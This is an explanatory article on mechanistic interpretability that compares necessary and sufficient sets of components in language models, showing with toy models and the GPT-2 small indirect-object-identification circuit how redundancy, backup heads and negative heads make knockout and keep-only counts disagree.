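# Necessary and sufficient component sets in language models with self-repair and redundancy

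## What do necessary and sufficient mean for the parts of a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Much of this work consists of finding circuits, each a set of components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A component is any part of the model that researchers can switch off separately, usually an attention head but sometimes a neuron or a connection between two parts (an edge). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. The number of components that a behaviour depends on is therefore itself a result.

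Researchers arrive at that number in two ways. They remove components and see what stops working, which gives evidence about what is necessary, or they keep only some components and see what still works, which gives evidence about what is sufficient. When a model has redundant components, the two methods can give very different numbers for the same behaviour.

### The residual stream and the logit difference

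Language models of the transformer type read a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give every token in their vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well it would continue the text. Between the input and the logits, the model holds one long vector of numbers for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a plain sum: the token's original embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the start) plus the output of every layer so far. If x is the stream on entering an attention layer with heads h₁, h₂ and so on, the stream on leaving it is

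x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

A layer never overwrites the stream, though it can cancel earlier content by adding the negative of it.

Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. The heads in an attention layer run independently and in parallel. Each head moves information by reading the stream at some positions and writing to it at another. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector there through a bank of neurons and adding the result to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers often use, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, or 144 in all. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream, and a fixed matrix converts it into logits.

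Because the stream is a sum, each component adds its own amount to every logit, apart from the rescaling. That amount is the component's direct effect. A head also has indirect effects, because later heads and MLP layers use its output to compute their own. Removing a head therefore takes one term out of the sum and may change later terms as well.

The most studied circuit, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, is the one for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Its main score is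 the logit difference, or margin, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Probability grows exponentially with the logit, so a margin of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because words other than the two names can also follow.

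There are good reasons to score by margin rather than by probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name, John, by 1. This adds 1 to the margin of Mary over John whatever the rest of the model does. By contrast, a change of 2 logits can shift the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The margin is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. However, an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

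### Ablation

Ablating a component, or knocking it out, means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Researchers commonly replace the output with zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a set of reference texts (mean ablation), or its output on another text (resample ablation).

Zero isn't necessarily a neutral replacement for a head's output. Later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant offset, so a zero could disturb them even if the head carried no information about the names. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used means instead. They averaged the head's output over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, so that neither of the first two names was the right continuation. This average keeps what the sentences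 have in common, such as the fact that a name is due at this point, but discards which name it is.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value helps define the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that make the model output a name at all, while under mean ablation it needs only those that determine which name. In one toy model, a connection belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but was unnecessary under resampling.

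After choosing the replacement value, the experimenter chooses which components receive it. A single knockout ablates one component, a joint knockout ablates several at once, and a keep-only test ablates everything outside a chosen set. Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the average margin when only the set C is intact, and F(M) for the margin of the full model M, so C preserves a share F(C)/F(M) of the behaviour. A set of heads that by itself gave GPT-2 small a margin of 2.67 would preserve 75% of the behaviour. Here, "by itself" means that the other heads are off, since the MLP layers always stay on in these experiments.

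In a model with 144 heads, an experimenter can quickly run all 144 single knockouts. Joint knockouts and keep-only tests apply to subsets of heads, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so any study of these tests has to sample or search.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same idea, in which the replacement comes from a text that the experimenter chooses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses a modified prompt that lacks the signal the behaviour depends on, for example one with the names changed. In the third run, the experimenter copies the activation of a chosen component from one of these runs into the other, and the model recomputes everything after it.

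Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary to maintain it. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and if the behaviour comes back, the component was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not mirror images, and show why with two small circuits in which components A and B feed a component C:

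- If C works only when both A and B do (an AND gate), noising either A or B breaks the behaviour. Denoising either one achieves nothing, because the other is still corrupted.
- If C works when at least one of them does (an OR gate), noising either A or B has no effect, because the other is still clean. Denoising either one restores the behaviour.

An experimenter who uses only noising will thus overlook both inputs of an OR gate, the arrangement that redundant heads resemble.

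Denoising is also a weaker test than the keep-only test, although both are described as tests of sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. The neuron alone would fail a keep-only test, because with the head ablated it would never receive "Nobel". Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which may be much smaller than the full circuit. Similarly, Miller and colleagues point out that when clean activations are patched into a corrupted run to test a circuit made of edges, the clean signal can travel onward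 through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting all the outside connections in a clean run instead forces the signal through the circuit. This second procedure is the keep-only test, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient by noising everything outside it.

The labels vary across the literature. Makou and colleagues pair noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency, as does the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models. A figure caption in Bereska and Gavves's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reverses the pairing. When a paper uses "sufficient" without defining it, readers have to check which activations went into which run.

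### Pass marks, minimal sets and breaking sets

All these experiments yield a number, but necessity and sufficiency are yes-or-no properties. A pass mark turns the number into a yes or no by setting the share of the behaviour, say 90% of the margin, that must survive for the behaviour to count as preserved. Hadad and colleagues include the same step in their formal definitions, as a test that returns true or false for any candidate circuit.

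A component is individually necessary if removing it alone from the intact model takes the behaviour below the pass mark. A breaking set is a set of components that, when removed together, take the behaviour below the pass mark, so an individually necessary component is a breaking set with one member. A set is sufficient if it passes the keep-only test. It is a minimal sufficient set if it passes but no subset that leaves out at least one of its members does.

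Authors who call a whole circuit necessary normally mean that it is a breaking set. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) defines a circuit as necessary if ablating it from the model removes the behaviour. This definition doesn't require any single member to be indispensable. The paper also shows how easily "necessary" and "sufficient" can refer to different behaviours. In a model with about a billion parameters, it identifies a subset of 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters that closely reproduces predictions from the current token alone when the others are set to zero. Such subsets are sufficient for these simple predictions, but they are necessary for ordinary language modelling, because ablating them badly damages the model's general ability to predict text.

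Removing members one at a time is not enough to show that a sufficient set is minimal. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node 1 outputs x₂, nodes 2 and 3 both output x₁, nodes 4 and 5 both output the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ (1 if exactly one of them is 1), and node 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs the exclusive-or of all six, which equals x₂, and a circuit passes only if it matches this output on every input. The set {1, 2, 3} passes, and removing any one node makes it fail. It is still not minimal, because nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other and node 1 passes by itself. Minimal sufficient sets can also differ in size, since {1} and {2, 4} are both minimal.

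In the intact toy network, nodes 1 to 5 are each necessary, because losing any one of them disrupts the cancellation, but one node is sufficient on its own. This is possible only if adding components to a set that passes the test can make the set fail. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components never has this effect. Tests on language models are not guaranteed to be monotonic, because some heads make the right answer less likely.

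### A worked case

An invented model with two heads shows how much the verdicts depend on the replacement value and the pass mark. The model answers yes-or-no questions, and its margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Only heads A and B contribute to the margin, and neither head's contribution depends on the other's. When the correct answer is yes, A adds 3 and B adds 1, for a margin of 4. When it is no, A adds 1 and B adds −3, for a margin of −2, so the model gets both right. Over equal numbers of yes and no questions, A's mean contribution is 2 and B's is −1.

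The behaviour to explain is the margin of 4 on the yes question. With only two heads, knocking out one is the same experiment as keeping only the other. For instance, if A keeps its own value and B gets its mean value, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2, or 50% of the original.

| Replacement value | A kept, B ablated | B kept, A ablated | Necessary heads at 40% | Necessary heads at 70% | Necessary heads at 80% |
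|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) | A | A | A and B |
| Mean | 2 (50%) | 3 (75%) | none | B | A and B |
| Resampled from the "no" question | 0 (0%) | 2 (50%) | B | A and B | A and B |

At a pass mark of 70%, head A is the only necessary head under zero ablation, and it is sufficient by itself. Under mean ablation of the same model, this is true of head B instead, and under resampling both heads are needed. Head A leans towards "yes" on every question, and zero ablation removes that lean while mean ablation leaves most of it in place. At 80%, both heads are necessary under all three methods.

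With mean ablation and a 40% pass mark, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. The lenient pass mark causes this result here, but redundancy can cause it at any pass mark. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical chains of components side by side and performs the task if either chain works. Suppose each chain has five heads. The first chain passes the keep-only test with the full margin, and it is a minimal sufficient set because it fails if any of its heads is removed. But if an experimenter knocks out any one of the ten heads in the intact model, the other chain still produces the answer and the margin does not change, so no single head is necessary. Chang and Bergen class this kind of redundant circuit as sufficient but not necessary.

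## Why does redundancy make the counts disagree?

Single knockouts, joint knockouts and keep-only tests all measure the same function v(S), the share of the behaviour that survives when only the components in S are intact. For the full model, v equals 1. Single knockouts measure v on the n sets that lack exactly one of the model's n components, while a search for a small sufficient set measures it on much smaller sets. Redundancy keeps v close to 1 when one component is missing, but v can still fall to 0 when several are. In that case, single knockouts are a poor guide to how many components the behaviour needs.

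### Three toy models

The earlier model with two parallel chains can be extended to three components per chain: A₁, A₂, A₃ and B₁, B₂, B₃. Here v(S) is 1 if S contains all the A's or all the B's, and 0 otherwise. As before, no component is individually necessary, and each chain is a minimal sufficient set, now with three members. The union of these two sets contains all six components. Knocking out any number of components in one chain has no effect, because the behaviour fails only when both chains lose a member. The smallest breaking sets therefore have two members, one from each chain, and there are 3 × 3 = 9 of them.

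In a model with three components, all of them required, v is 1 for the full set and 0 for the other seven subsets. Each component is individually necessary and forms a breaking set by itself, and the only sufficient set is the full set.

Suppose that ten components each supply 10% of the behaviour whatever the others do, and that the pass mark is 80%. Removing one component leaves 90% and removing two leaves 80%, which still passes, but removing three leaves 70%, which fails. No component is individually necessary, any three form a breaking set, and any eight form a minimal sufficient set. There are 45 such sufficient sets, and together they include all ten components.

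| Toy model | Individually necessary | Smallest breaking set | Smallest sufficient set | Union of minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains of three, either enough | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Three components, all required | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten components at 10% each, 80% pass mark | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

The number of necessary components found by single knockouts doesn't determine the size of the minimal sufficient set, or vice versa. The two-chain and all-required models both have minimal sufficient sets of three components, but single knockouts find no necessary components in the two-chain model and three in the all-required model. The two-chain and additive models both have no necessary components, but the two-chain model can run on three components and the additive model needs eight.

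The pass mark affects the counts only in the additive model, since the two-chain model gives the same counts at any pass mark above zero. In the additive model, a stricter pass mark makes the smallest sufficient set larger and the smallest breaking set smaller. If k of the ten components are just enough to pass, the smallest breaking set has 10 − k + 1 members, because removing that many leaves k − 1. At a pass mark of 95%, all ten components are needed, so each is individually necessary. At 50%, five are enough, and breaking the behaviour takes six removals.

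### What holds when adding components never hurts

Suppose the full set of components N passes the test and the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing set never makes it fail. Two general relations then connect the counts.

A component is individually necessary exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. If component i is individually necessary, N without i fails the test. Under a monotonic test, every subset of a failing set also fails, so every sufficient set must contain i. If i is not individually necessary, N without i passes, and we can remove more components from it until we reach a passing set with no passing proper subset. This is a minimal sufficient set that doesn't contain i.

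The other relation is that a set B is a breaking set exactly when it is a hitting set, meaning that it shares at least one member with every sufficient set. Suppose some sufficient set S has no member in B. Then N without B contains S, so it passes by monotonicity, and B is not a breaking set. Conversely, if B is not a breaking set, then N without B passes and is itself a sufficient set that shares no member with B. The minimal breaking sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets.

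Conversely, a set is sufficient exactly when it hits every breaking set. In the two-chain model, a set that lacks both Aᵢ and Bⱼ misses the breaking pair {Aᵢ, Bⱼ}. A set that hits all nine pairs must therefore contain all the A's or all the B's, which is the condition for passing.

Hadad and colleagues prove the relation in both directions for the smallest sets and use it to search for small circuits. Their procedure ablates each component, then every pair, and so on, and records which ablations break the behaviour. After each round, it computes the smallest set that includes at least one component from every breaking set found so far. No sufficient set can be smaller than this one, so if it passes the test for sufficiency, it is the smallest sufficient set.

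With only single knockouts, the lower bound is the number of individually necessary components, so single knockouts reveal very little about redundant models. In the two-chain model they give a bound of 0, and pairs raise it to the correct value of 3. In the additive model, singles and pairs both give 0, and triples give 8. Hadad and colleagues tried the procedure on a 31-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, using breaking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit they found was smaller than the bound, and some circuits from a simpler greedy search matched it. The same experiment on GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 144 single knockouts, 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

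### How a negative head breaks the relations

A negative head can make a passing set fail. For example, heads A and B might each add 3 to the margin while a negative head C subtracts 2, for a total of 4. With a pass mark of 70%, a set needs a margin of at least 2.8. Removing A leaves B and C with a margin of 3 − 2 = 1, or 25%, so A is individually necessary, and so is B. However, A alone has a margin of 3, or 75%, and passes, as does B alone, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}.

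Both relations fail here. Two heads are individually necessary, but the minimal sufficient sets have no member in common. The set {A} is a breaking set but shares no member with the sufficient set {B}. The number of individually necessary heads (two) also exceeds the size of the smallest sufficient set (one), which can't happen under a monotonic test.

The counts disagree more if the test also rejects margins far above the original. Removing C raises the margin to 6, or 150% of the original. If that counts as a failure, all three heads are individually necessary, while one is still sufficient. Hadad and colleagues construct a similar case with three hidden units, two that add x and one that subtracts x, for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any one unit changes the output, although one of the units that add x would be enough by itself.

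Definitions of necessity that agree for monotonic tests give different results in such models. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, describe a necessary circuit as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. They treat which neurons the network needs in its current configuration as a separate question. In the three-head model, the minimal sufficient circuits share no head, but the intact model needs both A and B. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, use a definition from neuroscience in which a set of neurons is "vital" if it contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit. Removing A breaks the intact model, but the set {A} isn't vital because B can work alone.

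Hadad and colleagues show that a sufficiently demanding test is monotonic, meaning that restoring a component to a circuit that passes cannot make it fail. The circuit has to match the model on every input in a range, whatever combination of values the ablated components take from a range at least as wide. The component's true value was already among the possible replacements, so restoring it only narrows the set of situations the circuit has to withstand. Ordinary tests use one replacement value and lack this guarantee. Hadad and colleagues checked circuits that they had found with zero or mean ablation in four small image models, and only 33% to 63% of those circuits still matched the model across the full range of replacement values.

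### Active copies, dormant backups and additive spread

A behaviour can survive single knockouts for three different reasons, which a model with two components A and B is enough to illustrate.

With active copies, A and B both write the answer all the time. Suppose each writes 4 and a later component caps the total at 4, so the second copy adds nothing. With a dormant backup, A writes 4 and B writes nothing while A works, but B reads A's output and writes 4 when A's signal is missing. With additive spread, A and B each write 2, and neither changes its output when the other is removed.

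| Arrangement | Margin, both intact | Margin without A | Margin without B | Margin without both | B's output, A intact | B's output, A ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active copies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Dormant backup | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Additive spread | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Active copies and dormant backups have identical margins in every row of tests, so every count based on v is the same for both: no component is necessary, the smallest breaking set has two components, and there are two minimal sufficient sets of one component each. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to record B's own output with and without A. The difference affects how to interpret the union of minimal sufficient sets. With active copies, the union lists components that are at work in the intact model, but with a dormant backup, it includes a component that contributes nothing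 until something else fails.

Additive spread is easier to recognise than copies or backups. Removing A or B alone lowers the margin by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4, the sum of the separate effects. With copies or backups, removing either component alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the whole margin. As additive spread extends over more components, each one's effect shrinks, and eventually the model passes after any single knockout, as in the ten-component model.

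Real backups may be incomplete, and whether they count then depends on the pass mark. If B writes only 3 when A is ablated, 75% of the margin remains. At a pass mark of 70%, neither component is necessary and there are two minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B}. At 80%, A is individually necessary and {A} is the only minimal sufficient set, so no count includes B.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study the same problem at the level of edges. They treat a circuit as a combination of AND and OR gates, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs.

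Those examples showed that noising inputs one at a time misses the inputs of an OR gate, and denoising them one at a time misses the inputs of an AND gate. Each input of an ADDER gate changes the output independently, so either intervention detects all of them.

Automated searches don't simply test every edge once in the intact model, and how they proceed determines how much of an OR gate they find. Chen and colleagues compare three methods, all of which normally use noising:

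- ACDC is a greedy search that works backwards from the output. It corrupts one edge at a time and leaves the edge corrupted if the output barely changes. The OR input that it tests first looks irrelevant, so ACDC discards it. The other input is now the only one left, and ACDC keeps it.
- EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge while all the others stay clean. Both OR inputs appear to have almost no effect, so EAP finds neither.
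- EdgePruning learns which edges to keep by rewarding circuits that are both faithful and small. One OR input is enough for faithfulness and a second only adds to the size, so it keeps one. Which one depends on the starting values.

With denoising, each method has the corresponding difficulty with AND gates. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which outputs 1 unless ablated. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate, because it equals 1 only when both heads are on. 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate, because it equals 1 when at least one head is on. For the ADDER gate, they raised the second head's output to 1.5, so the sum is 2.5 with both heads on and 1 or 1.5 with only one on.

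Comparing the results of the two interventions lets us sort the edges by gate. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues also run a combined search that scores each edge by the sum of its noising and denoising effects, to recover all three kinds.

Chen and colleagues derive two different smallest circuits from these definitions. The first reproduces the model's output in full, which requires every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. It is a minimal sufficient set at a pass mark of 100%. The second makes the behaviour fail when the circuit is ablated, which is what they mean by completeness. It needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate, and it is a minimal breaking set if breaking means total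 loss of the behaviour. In the two-chain toy model, the same asymmetry gives a sufficient set with all three members of one chain and a breaking set with one member of each chain.

The derivation assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. With several layers of gates, a breaking set can be smaller than the one the rule gives. Chen and colleagues draw a toy circuit in which a two-input AND gate and a two-input OR gate both feed an ADDER gate, for six edges in all. Their rule leaves out one AND edge, which gives a breaking set of five edges, but cutting the two edges into the ADDER gate is enough to disable the whole circuit.

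They then applied the three search methods to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, choosing a later year to complete a date range, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun. Their circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges. At equal size, ablating a circuit from the combined search damaged performance more than ablating one from noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP misses OR gates entirely. When they kept only the circuit, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits.

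Chen and colleagues also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many edges differed between pairs of the resulting circuits. If noising keeps an arbitrary input of each OR gate, its circuits should vary more from run to run than those of the combined search. For indirect object identification, the table gives the average number of differing edges under noising minus the average under the combined search.

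| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Two EdgePruning circuits of 1,000 edges thus differed by about 90 more edges under noising than under the combined search. EAP varied least, which fits the explanation because EAP doesn't choose arbitrarily between OR inputs. The extra variation under noising grows with circuit size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to finding more OR gates. However, for EdgePruning it stays between 8% and about 10% of the edges at every size, so the growth may only reflect the larger number of edges.

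The gates that ACDC found also support the link with redundancy. The inputs of an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, while AND gates usually combined heads with different roles. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

It is harder to say how much of the circuit is redundant. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, the comparison mislabels ADDER edges as AND edges. If it has many fewer, the comparison mislabels them as OR edges. Chen and colleagues therefore use circuits of about equal size. But if two circuits have the same number of edges, each must also have the same number of edges that the other lacks. Matching the sizes may therefore partly explain why they report nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges for ACDC. EAP and EdgePruning produced much smaller proportions of OR edges in the same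 model.

The gate analysis also doesn't cover dormant backups well, because the simple OR gate describes active copies, whose clean outputs already contain the answer. Suppose A writes the answer in the clean run and its backup B is idle. Noising B has no effect because A still writes the answer, and denoising B has no effect because it only copies B's idle output into the corrupted run. A keep-only test with A ablated does detect B, because B then recomputes its output and takes over.

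### Four notions of a minimal circuit

Researchers mean different things by "minimal circuit", even when the test is fixed. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions, which give different results on their exclusive-or network. The network's six nodes output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. A set of nodes passes the test if the exclusive-or of its outputs is x₂.

| Notion | What a passing set must satisfy | Example |
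|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular member makes it fail | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member makes it fail | {1, 2, 3} |
| Subset-minimal | None of its proper subsets passes | {2, 4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing set in the network has fewer members | {1} |

A minimal sufficient set is a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, but that set is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes makes it fail. The full network is a better example of the difference. It is quasi-minimal because it fails without node 1, but it is not locally minimal because it passes without node 6.

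Weaker notions of minimality take far fewer tests to achieve. A binary search by Adolfi and colleagues puts the components in some order and repeatedly halves the range containing a point where removing one more component makes the circuit fail. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this would take 8 tests. It yields a quasi-minimal circuit, in which one component is known to be indispensable but an unknown number of others may be superfluous, so the circuit's size means little. A greedy pass that tries to remove each head once takes 144 tests. Repeating the pass until no single head can be removed without the circuit failing gives a locally minimal circuit, and takes up to 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 tests.

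If the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component only if the current circuit fails without it. The final circuit is a subset of that circuit, so it also fails without the component.

Subset-minimal circuits can still be much larger than the smallest one when the model has redundant routes of different lengths. Suppose a chain of two components and a separate chain of six can each perform the task. A greedy search that tries removing the short chain's components first will remove both, because the long chain still works. It then has to keep all six components of the long chain, although the smallest sufficient set has two. Single knockouts in the full model find no necessary component.

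### How hard is it to find the smallest set?

Adolfi and colleagues study this question for multilayer perceptrons in which every neuron is a component. One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. They show that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Many of the circuit problems they analyse are also hard to approximate, for example when the circuit only has to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or when the algorithm only has to be correct with high probability.

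Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove a related result about inputs rather than components in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They consider the smallest set of input variables that determines a classifier's output with a given probability. Returning all d variables gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest for any α above zero, even when α is so small that this would barely improve on returning every variable.

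In recurrent networks, even the individually necessary neurons are hard to find. Sharma and Srivastava prove that finding them is PSPACE-hard, as is finding the smallest sufficient circuit. This means that both problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They are this hard because simulating such a network until its output neuron fires, if it ever does, is already PSPACE-hard. In a transformer, a single forward pass gives the result of a knockout, so one knockout per component finds all the individually necessary ones. Only the search over combinations becomes unmanageable.

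These results all concern worst cases, and the problems might be easier for trained language models. Adolfi and colleagues consider worst-case analysis appropriate because so little is known about which assumptions would make the problems tractable. Hitting-set problems are also NP-complete in general, but Hadad and colleagues point out that modern solvers often handle them efficiently in practice. Their lower bound requires a monotonic test, though, and a negative head can invalidate the bound. The size of a circuit reported in a language model is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set, which may be considerably smaller.

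## How many attention heads does GPT-2 small need to pick the right name?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They also describe a circuit half that size that matches the full model's margin between the two names more closely. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the 26 heads as a reference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, checks its search algorithms against them.

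### The 26 heads and their roles

The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found its heads by working backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. They take a head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names and insert it into the original run, but only along the direct route to a chosen target. All other heads keep their original outputs, while the MLP layers on the route recompute theirs. When the target is the logits, the change in the margin measures the head's direct effect, including its effect through the MLP layers.

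Patching three heads in this way, the name movers, clearly lowered the margin, while patching two others, the negative heads, clearly raised it. The next step targeted the part of the name movers that determines where they attend. This led to the S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, here John), and the same process continued back to the early layers. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

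| Role | Heads | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which gives another signal of the repetition |
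| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 8 | Take over from the name movers after a knockout |

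Each head belongs to the circuit only at the position where it does this job, so the circuit contains 18% of the heads but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested each role separately. For example, they passed names through each name mover's weights and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring outputs. This happened more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads did the opposite just as reliably. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which reuses the circuit, lists 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues.

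The four S-inhibition heads largely determine which name the model avoids. They carry two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones that had both signals reversed, the margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Reversing only the position signal lowered the margin to −0.99, and reversing only the identity signal lowered it to 1.77.

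The count of 26 excludes the MLP layers, which show a pattern similar to that of redundant heads. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but knocking out all of them together lowered the margin to −1.1.

### The backup heads

Because several heads shared each role, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any copies of the name movers by knocking out all three known ones at once. To their surprise, the margin fell by only about 5%, to roughly 3.4. So the three heads with the largest positive direct effects in the intact model are not a breaking set at a pass mark of 90%.

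Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the name movers knocked out. Heads that had raised the margin slightly were now the main contributors. The negative heads lowered the margin less than before, and head 10.7 raised it. They chose the eight heads that had a direct effect above 2% after the knockout and no other role in the circuit, and called them backup name movers. They describe the choice as arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The total of 26 heads therefore depends partly on this cutoff.

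In the intact model, the eight heads behaved in several different ways:

- Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resembled name movers in what they attended to and what they wrote.
- Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to both names and copied both.
- One (11.2) attended more to the first "John" and mainly raised the logit of "John", the wrong answer.
- One (9.7) attended to the second "John". The main text says that it copied this name, but an appendix says that it wrote negatively.

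Only some of these heads fit the toy arrangements of active copies and dormant backups. The first four look like weak active copies. The others were already active before the knockout, but in different roles from the name movers, and at least one was making the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

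### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backups made it unclear which heads belong in the circuit, so Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for deciding. As before, F(C) is the average margin when only the heads in C are intact, and M is the full model. C \ K means C without the heads in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
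- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there should be a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

In the model with two parallel chains, either chain alone is faithful but not complete. If K is the whole chain, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the full model still works through the other chain. The union of both chains is complete. It also meets the minimality criterion, because once one chain is removed, removing any component of the other destroys the behaviour.

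This idea of minimality differs from the four that Hadad and colleagues distinguish. The union of the two chains isn't even quasi-minimal, because no single removal makes it fail.

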